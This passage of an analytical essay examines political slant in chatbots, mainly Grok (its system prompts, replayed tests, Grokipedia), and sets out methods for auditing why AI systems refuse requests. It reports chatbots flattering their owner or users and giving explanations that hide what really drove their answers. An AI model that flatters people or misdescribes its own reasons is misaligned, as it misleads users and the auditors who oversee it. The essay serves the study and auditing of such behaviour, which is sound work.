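Willison found no instruction to consult Musk, though one would have been the obvious explanation. Grok readily printed its system prompt and search tool instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok ran broader searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. When another user asked much the same question as Willison had, Grok looked for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

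Willison guessed that the model looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave the same explanation on 15 July. But eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* reports that in tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only for certain questions.

The searches were therefore a side effect, one that xAI's testing should have caught, since Willison reproduced them on his first attempt. They also show that an owner's opinions can influence a chatbot's answers even if nobody at the company arranges it. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" and not on the stated opinions of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The company would have had little reason to add that line if it had wanted Grok to defer to Musk, except perhaps to end the bad publicity.

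The line did not stop Grok from flattering Musk. In November 2025, 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* collected answers in which Grok also rated Musk a better role model than Jesus. 404 Media wrote that somebody had apparently reprogrammed Grok. That is possible, but Grok 4 had already singled out Musk without being told to, and it is unclear from the answers alone which happened this time.

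### The same 41 questions

The best evidence that xAI's instructions changed Grok's politics comes from a 2025 New York Times analysis. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They asked the questions through Grok's API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used, and compared the answers.

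With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy.

This method is strong because it changes only one thing. Let y(q, p) be the position of Grok's answer to question *q* under prompt *p*, from left to right. The average effect of replacing prompt *A* with prompt *B* over *n* questions is

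Δ = (1/n) Σ [y(q, B) − y(q, A)]

If the reporters use the same model throughout, its training data and post-training are the same for both answers and cannot explain the difference between them. Comparing Grok with ChatGPT would not support this conclusion, because the two systems differ at every stage.

Chance can still produce a difference, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Kröger and Barkett tested a way to rule this out. They asked a model the same five questions repeatedly under two prompts, turned the answers into vectors, and measured how similar the average vectors were. They then shuffled the answers to each question between the two groups many times. If *N* is the number of shuffles and *c* the number in which the groups came out at least as dissimilar as the real ones, then

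p = c / N

A small *p* means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The researchers tried this with Grok 4's published system prompt and a copy they had rewritten to favour a conservative Christian outlook. The test detected all 37 cases in which the prompts differed and raised no false alarms in the 13 in which they were the same. However, the researchers wrote only one altered version, and the method can also react to a spelling mistake in a prompt. The test shows that the answers have changed, but someone still has to read them to find out whether their political slant has changed.

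The Times's reconstruction probably did not match the public Grok exactly. If the May prompt was still in use in June, the public Grok gave an X user a clear answer about right-wing violence, while the reconstructed version, given the same prompt, avoided the question. The public Grok can read the surrounding thread and search X, and in July it was also following unpublished prompt lines. The experiment therefore shows that the prompts could move Grok's answers to the right, but not precisely how far they moved the answers X users saw.

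xAI also sold businesses a version without the public Grok's editorial instructions. The Times found that its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This agrees with the main result and suggests that the slant came largely from the instructions.

The evidence for intent is stronger here than in any dispute over images of people. Musk objected to a particular answer and promised to change it, xAI then told Grok to distrust the media, and the answer reversed. These events are much more likely if Musk wanted the reversal than if he did not. But the published instruction did not dictate the new answer, because it called for well-substantiated claims and several studies support the answer that Musk had said was false.

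Musk's control had limits. On social questions such as abortion and discrimination, Grok still leaned left after the changes, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that these answers had even moved further left. A few sentences in a prompt compete with everything the model learned in training. In a post of 13 July, quoted by Maginative (2025), Musk himself blamed the training data, complaining that the internet held far more left-wing than right-wing nonsense because "The right doesn't write very much!" Blunter instructions might have overcome the data, but xAI had just learned that they could also have unwanted effects.

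### Grok in 2026

xAI's instructions to Grok became harder to find. The company's GitHub page still listed an archive of prompts in October 2025. But in April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products. Either xAI had stopped updating its archive or Willison did not count it.

Khetan and Khetan (2026) quote a line from what they call Grok's latest prompt in *PoliticsBench*. The line allows Grok to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer or a particular format on a subjective political question, and to "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" instead. Its wording favours neither side, so only Grok's answers can show whether Grok has a slant.

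Khetan and Khetan measured such answers by giving eight models 20 role-playing scenarios, such as a dispute over a union or a city's treatment of migrants. Three language models scored the responses from −100 (fully conservative) to 100 (fully liberal). Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 30.8, that the true average could plausibly lie anywhere from about −22 to 7:

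−7.8 ± 2.09 × 30.8 / √20

By that measure, Grok is not clearly right of centre. But zero may be the wrong centre, because the judges gave a score of 15.5 to a deliberately balanced response that Khetan and Khetan showed them. Measured from 15.5, Claude is about nine points to the left and Grok is about 23 points to the right, a gap that would rarely occur by chance. This adjustment relies on a single balanced response, and Grok was also one of the judges.

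An average can also hide differences in how a chatbot treats its users. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested six systems in 7,500 scripted conversations. The scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers, while OpenAI's system agreed with everyone. All six systems agreed with the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza, so Grok was evidently able to agree with liberals on other subjects.

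Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. Grok 3 agreed with both liberals and conservatives about abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservatives. Musk said he wanted to move Grok in this direction, but xAI could have changed both the training and the instructions between versions, so the comparison does not show which was responsible. Uneven treatment also does not prove intent. Anthropic's owners have made no comparable demands, yet Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, though without agreeing with them, and hardly ever answered anyone else.

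On climate change, Grok's answers were the most accommodating of the six towards sceptics. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler had already noticed Grok 3 repeating familiar arguments of climate deniers that earlier versions had not used, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. When a reporter asked Grok about this, its reply attributed the change to xAI's efforts, under Musk's direction, to make it "politically neutral". That may be true, but it is weak evidence, as was ChatGPT's explanation of its trouble with Smith's arm.

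Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, allows a more specific test of Musk's influence. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. They used software to estimate whether the author of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. For 1,022 of the politicians they also had a score *x* based on votes in Congress, from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. Grokipedia's shift to the right, relative to Wikipedia, was roughly

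0.067 + 0.227x

The biography moves 0.18 to the right at *x* = 0.5 and about 0.05 to the left at *x* = −0.5. The software cannot reliably distinguish endorsing a politician's views from describing them at length, so some of this shift may reflect what the biographies cover rather than their slant.

If the model had been serving Musk's interests directly, it should have given extra help to Republicans in races where his political action committee spent money. Their biographies shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races without his money, a difference well within the range of chance. With only 27 and 31 politicians in the two groups, the comparison could have missed a small effect. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. That would make the stretching a side effect and explain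 why the biographies of the most liberal Democrats moved left, which Musk had never asked for.

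## How to test why a system does not produce something

The New York Times could replay Grok's instructions because xAI had published them. Most outside investigators start with less, often a screenshot. In a hypothetical case, a user posts that an image app refused twelve times in a row to draw "a Sikh man at an airport" and accuses the company of prejudice against Sikhs.

### Fixing the claim

One good picture refutes the claim that the app won't draw Sikh men at airports. The claim that it refuses to draw them more often than other men could still be true after many good pictures, so testing it requires comparing the two groups. Before starting, the investigator has to choose which claim to test and decide what counts as a failure. A refusal counts, but an offer to draw the man in a park instead is harder to classify.

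Whether a test counts partial refusals as refusals can change its result. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the request and compared the prediction with the response. GPT-5.2's predictions were right 88.9% of the time when partial refusals counted as refusals, but only 56.8% of the time when they didn't. Under the stricter definition, a Llama model that had been less accurate than GPT-5.2 scored higher.

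The investigator also needs to record the product, the model named on the screen, the date, the country, the account type and the settings, because two people who type the same words may not be running the same test. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, noticed that Meta's Emu used information about the user when it made pictures in WhatsApp. Using a new account with memory turned off, and starting a new conversation for each request, removes most of the influence of user information.

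The type of prompt should suit the claim. Colombo, Niederer and De Gaetano (2026), in *From prompt engineering to prompt design*, recommend ambiguous prompts for studying bias, comparisons across models and terms, and provocative prompts for studying moderation. The airport complaint calls for comparing "a Sikh man at an airport" with "a Hindu man at an airport", then putting each man in a park. If the Sikh prompt fails only at the airport, the system is reacting to the combination, perhaps through a check for terrorism. If it also fails in the park, the word "Sikh" is enough to cause the failure. Sending the four prompts in random order ensures that an update halfway through affects them all about equally.

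### How many tries are enough

Twelve failures in twelve tries sound conclusive. But if the true success rate is *p*, the probability of twelve straight failures is (1 − p)¹², which stays above 5% until

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

The app could therefore succeed about one time in five and still have refused this user every time. The 22% is a one-sided 95% bound. After *n* failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 failures to show that the success rate is below 1%.

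Now suppose the investigator sends each airport prompt 100 times, and the app refuses the Sikh man 44 times and the Hindu man 30 times. The 95% interval for the difference is

0.44 − 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) ≈ 0.14 ± 0.13

or roughly 1 to 27 percentage points. The app probably does treat the two prompts differently, but the gap could be trivial or very large. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 700 requests per prompt.

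The 44% also seems to contradict the original complaint, because at that rate twelve refusals in a row would happen only about once in 19,000 times. The company may have changed the app in between. But if a million people had each made the request twelve times, about 50 would have seen only refusals, and they would be the most likely to post about it. The 22% bound assumes that nobody selected the twelve tries because they failed.

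Retesting only the prompts that failed in a pilot is a mistake. Some of them failed by chance and will do better when rerun, which can look as if the company fixed the system. Researchers can use failed prompts to form a hypothesis, but they should test it with new ones.

Testing many groups also causes false alarms. If an investigator tries 20 independent pairs of prompts that the app treats identically, the probability that at least one pair shows a significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Publishing only that pair would be misleading.

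### The app and the model behind it

The next step is to send the same prompts through both the app and the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They used new accounts, a clean browser and a new chat for every question, asked each question five times, and sent the app and API versions within seconds of each other.

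The models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but worse in the app (90.8% against 93.9%), so a customer who used the API results to pick the less biased model for the app would have picked the wrong one.

Apps do not always differ from APIs in the same direction, so one cannot correct for this by applying the same adjustment to every model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that three of the four models tested flattered users more in the app. But DeepSeek's moral sycophancy, a measure of taking the user's side in a moral question, was 82.3% through the API and 43.0% in the app. The paper also cites evidence that the apps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 moderated sensitive prompts more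 strongly than their APIs did.

Averages can hide what users see. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. Under the same model name, Grok consistently scored 75 through the API but averaged 5.5 on the web. Hardly any web answers scored near that average, because the scores were split between zeros and partial credit.

If the API draws the Sikh man and the app refuses, the cause is probably something the company added around the model. But the app may also be running a different version of the model, which Wang and colleagues could not rule out. When they added circulating copies of the apps' system prompts to their API requests, the average gap, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. Either the cause lay elsewhere in the app or the copies were out of date.

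The form of a refusal can also help identify the stage that caused it. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages, canned messages that replace the model's answer, and refusals the model writes itself. Errors and canned messages suggest a separate check, while a refusal in the model's own words suggests post-training or the system prompt.

For pictures, the rewritten prompt is often the best evidence. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's current APIs returns it in a field called "revised_prompt". If the user asked for a turban and the rewritten prompt doesn't mention one, the investigator has found at least one cause, as the farm study did with its meadows.

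### Weighing two explanations

Suppose two explanations remain for the refusals at the airport. Either a separate check in the app blocks the request, or the model learned to refuse it in post-training. If the check is responsible and the API doesn't have it, the API should draw the picture nearly every time, say 95%. If post-training is responsible, the API should do no better than the app, which succeeded 56% of the time. The investigator sends ten requests through the API and gets nine pictures. The result favours the check by

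(0.95 / 0.56)⁹ × (0.05 / 0.44) ≈ 13

to one. An investigator who had thought post-training three times as likely as the check should now think the check about four times as likely as post-training.

The calculation depends on the predicted rates. If the API might be running a newer, less cautious model, an 80% success rate there could also be compatible with the post-training explanation. The ratio then falls to about 1.2, and the ten requests provide almost no evidence either way. Writing down the predictions before the test prevents the investigator from adjusting them to fit the results, and shows whether the test is worth running.

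### Updates, wording and judges

A company can change its system between two halves of a test without telling anyone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to detect such changes. The researchers repeatedly asked each model for a single token (a word or piece of a word) and recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible tokens. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests something has changed. They checked 189 API connections hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details.

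The same model name can also refer to different releases over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months. An image generator's instructions can change too. Popular AI recounts that a researcher extracted ChatGPT's image instructions in December 2023 and found a rule giving different ancestries "EQUAL probability". The rule was gone by the next month. Anyone who counted the faces of each ancestry in December and again in January could have attributed a difference caused by the new instructions to a new model or to chance.

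An investigator can't prevent updates to the system, but can send both mirrored prompts at the same time and repeat a few unchanged prompts throughout. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) does this continuously with Wikipedia pages. Its ChatGPT results come from GPT-4.1 up to July 2025 and from GPT-5 afterwards, so a jump in August 2025 could reflect the new model.

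The wording of a request matters as much as its timing. Meta's generator could change its answer when a user named the two people in a different order. In Gondil's experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across paraphrases of a request 75% of the time, compared with 87% to 89% for two Claude models. Sending one sentence a hundred times therefore gives a precise result for that sentence, but the result may not hold for a different wording. Sending ten phrasings ten times each would be a better use of the same hundred requests.

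With thousands of results, investigators usually let another AI model do the scoring. Its mistakes can create a difference that isn't there. Suppose the app fails on 30% of requests for both men, but the judge also marks a fifth of the good pictures of the Sikh man as failures. His measured failure rate becomes

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

which would produce the whole 14-point gap. If the judge makes mistakes equally often for both men, the opposite happens and a real gap looks smaller.

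Such error rates are realistic for automatic bias detectors. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026), a Gemini model agreed with human judgments of bias 92.7% of the time on pictures from open models but only 69.5% of the time on pictures from proprietary ones, so the researchers used human judgments for their main results. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) tested seven detectors on 6,000 pictures and found that some overestimated bias by up to 26.95%.

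The remedy is to have people score a sample from every group and compare their scores with the automated ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 100 responses to harmful requests. In 72 of 77 refusals, the AI judge correctly identified the model's stated reason for refusing, but it was less reliable on subtler features, such as whether the model implied that the user should behave better. Simpler prompts also help. Mucher and colleagues controlled the style of their pictures so that software could classify the people in them more reliably.

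### Asking the chatbot why

The cheapest test is to ask the app why it refused, and it is also one of the weakest. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, measured how well models' explanations match what actually changes their answers. They altered or removed one detail of a question at a time and asked it again. If P(y) is the original probability of answer *y* and P′(y) the probability after a change, the effect of the change is

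Σ P′(y) ln [P′(y) / P(y)]

summed over the possible answers, with zero meaning that nothing moved. They averaged this over the changes to a detail, then compared the result with how often the model's explanations cited that detail as a reason.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping at a bake sale, and GPT-4o had to say who was generally incompetent. It almost always answered that it couldn't tell. In its explanations, it always cited what the two men were doing, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help, though the scene was no less ambiguous.

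Mentioning rich and poor had evidently made the model cautious, but its explanation left this out. Matton and colleagues conclude that such explanations can "hide the influence of safety measures". They used 30 questions on this task and models from 2024 or earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still declined to choose when the mentions of wealth were removed. Newer models may explain themselves better, but an investigator would have to show that before relying on their explanations.

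The wording of a refusal can be the result of a rule. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes guidance for OpenAI's models that refusals should contain a brief apology and "a brief statement of inability to comply with the request". A model following this guidance will write "I can't help with that" even about things it could easily do, so anyone who reads the sentence literally will mistake a policy for a capability limit.

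When the 16 models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested refused harmful requests, they gave an ethical reason 70% of the time, gave no reason 23%, cited a policy 6% and claimed inability 1%. But developers train models to refuse such requests, so company policy presumably lay behind many of the ethical explanations. Explanations also varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 giving ethical reasons for 92% of its refusals and GPT-4o giving no reason for 92% of its own.

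Asking a system for its rule in advance works little better. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their policies on 45 kinds of harmful request and then tested them. Llama 3.3 stated a rule of absolute refusal for 36 of the 45, but its behaviour matched those rules only about 21% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini followed its stated rules 80% of the time but didn't state a clear one for 29% of the categories. Many of the test prompts were reworded versions of harmful requests, so some mismatches may have occurred because a model failed to recognise a request as harmful, not because it misdescribed its rule. One of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, also classified the stated rules, including its own.

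Gondil's results are the best evidence on the other side. The four models predicted their own refusals correctly between 80% and 96% of the time, though much less reliably for requests they refused only sometimes. But a model can predict that it will refuse a request without being able to explain why.

A chatbot's explanation is still useful as a lead. If it attributes the refusals to the airport in the request, the investigator can remove the airport and see whether the refusals stop.

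### Where output tests stop

Suppose the tests show that a separate check blocks depictions of Sikh men at airports. Someone may have written a rule about them. Or the company may have built a general check for terrorism and never tested it on depictions of Sikhs, or tested it, noticed the problem and not fixed it. Any of these can produce the same refusals.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an auditor needs at least access to a system's outputs, because they are concrete evidence about the particular system under examination. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had argued some months earlier that seeing outputs alone is not enough. They want auditors to see documents, data, deployment details and the findings of internal evaluations as well. For disputes like those over Meta's couples or the removed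 hijabs, the most useful records would be these:

- Test plans and results from before the release, which would show whether anyone had tried the request.
- The bug tracker, where a known fault has a date, a priority and perhaps a reason for postponing it.
- The instructions for the people who rated answers during post-training. These could show whether Alibaba had asked for answers that favour China.
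- Dated versions of the content policy, since a rule that appears only after a newspaper story can't explain the original failure.
- Documents and testimony from lawsuits. A court can order a company to hand over any of the other records, and the cases over Grok's edits may reach that stage.

Companies publish little of this but a good deal about safety. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on how well outsiders can follow changes to their models after release. The table shows six of those developers.

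| Company | Score out of 37 | Publishes safety figures | Names the exact version tested | Terms leave outside benchmarking unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | 20 | Yes | Partly | No |
| Google | 18 | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | 15 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | 15 | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | 8 | Yes | No | Yes |

One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so small differences in score mean little. The gaps that all the companies share are more informative. None of the nine ties its content policy to a particular version of a model, and none that runs a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives detailed safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't connect them to the versions programmers can select, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Published system prompts help where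 they exist, but cover only one stage.

Terms of service can discourage outsiders from running tests. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright, and five other companies have clauses against building competing products, which might also cover benchmarking. Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025, and the press reported that benchmarking was among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for tests done in good faith for research or auditing.

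### What a regulator can demand

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any voluntary disclosure by requiring the technical documentation for a general-purpose model to include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such documentation is close to a written record of intent, at least for the decisions the developer considers key.

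*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any additional information needed to assess whether the developer is complying with the Act. The request must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, could only engage with companies informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

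If the documents aren't enough, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code. Before requesting access, the office may also discuss internal testing with the developer.

These powers cover the app as well as the model. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT and Gemini both fit that description. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the office to investigate, and the office has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

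The Commission can demand a company's bug tracker only if it connects the request to an obligation in the Act. Wanting to know whether the company cared about Sikh travellers isn't enough. A formal answer would still be better evidence than anything now public. A test's absence from a published report is weak evidence, but if the company tells a regulator that it has no record of the test, and risks a fine for a false answer, it probably never ran it.

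### Secrecy and confidential access

Companies have real reasons to keep such records private. Someone who knows what a safety check looks for can evade it. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk even for their own work, which only describes how models phrase refusals. Rating instructions and training methods are also trade secrets, since a rival could copy in a week what took years to develop. A less creditable reason is that bug tracker entries can become evidence in a lawsuit.

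The risk of misuse is a strong reason to withhold a filter's settings, but a much weaker one for most of the records that would settle these disputes. For example, a dated note that someone at Meta had tried to generate a mixed-race couple before the release would not help an attacker. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors access to sensitive material with minimal security risk. The AI Act also requires national authorities to keep information they obtain through the AI Office confidential.

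Confidential access requires the public to trust an auditor whose evidence it can't see. Casper and colleagues say auditors should therefore disclose what access they had and which methods they used. Readers could then tell whether an auditor had searched the bug tracker for "Sikh" or had only typed prompts into the app.
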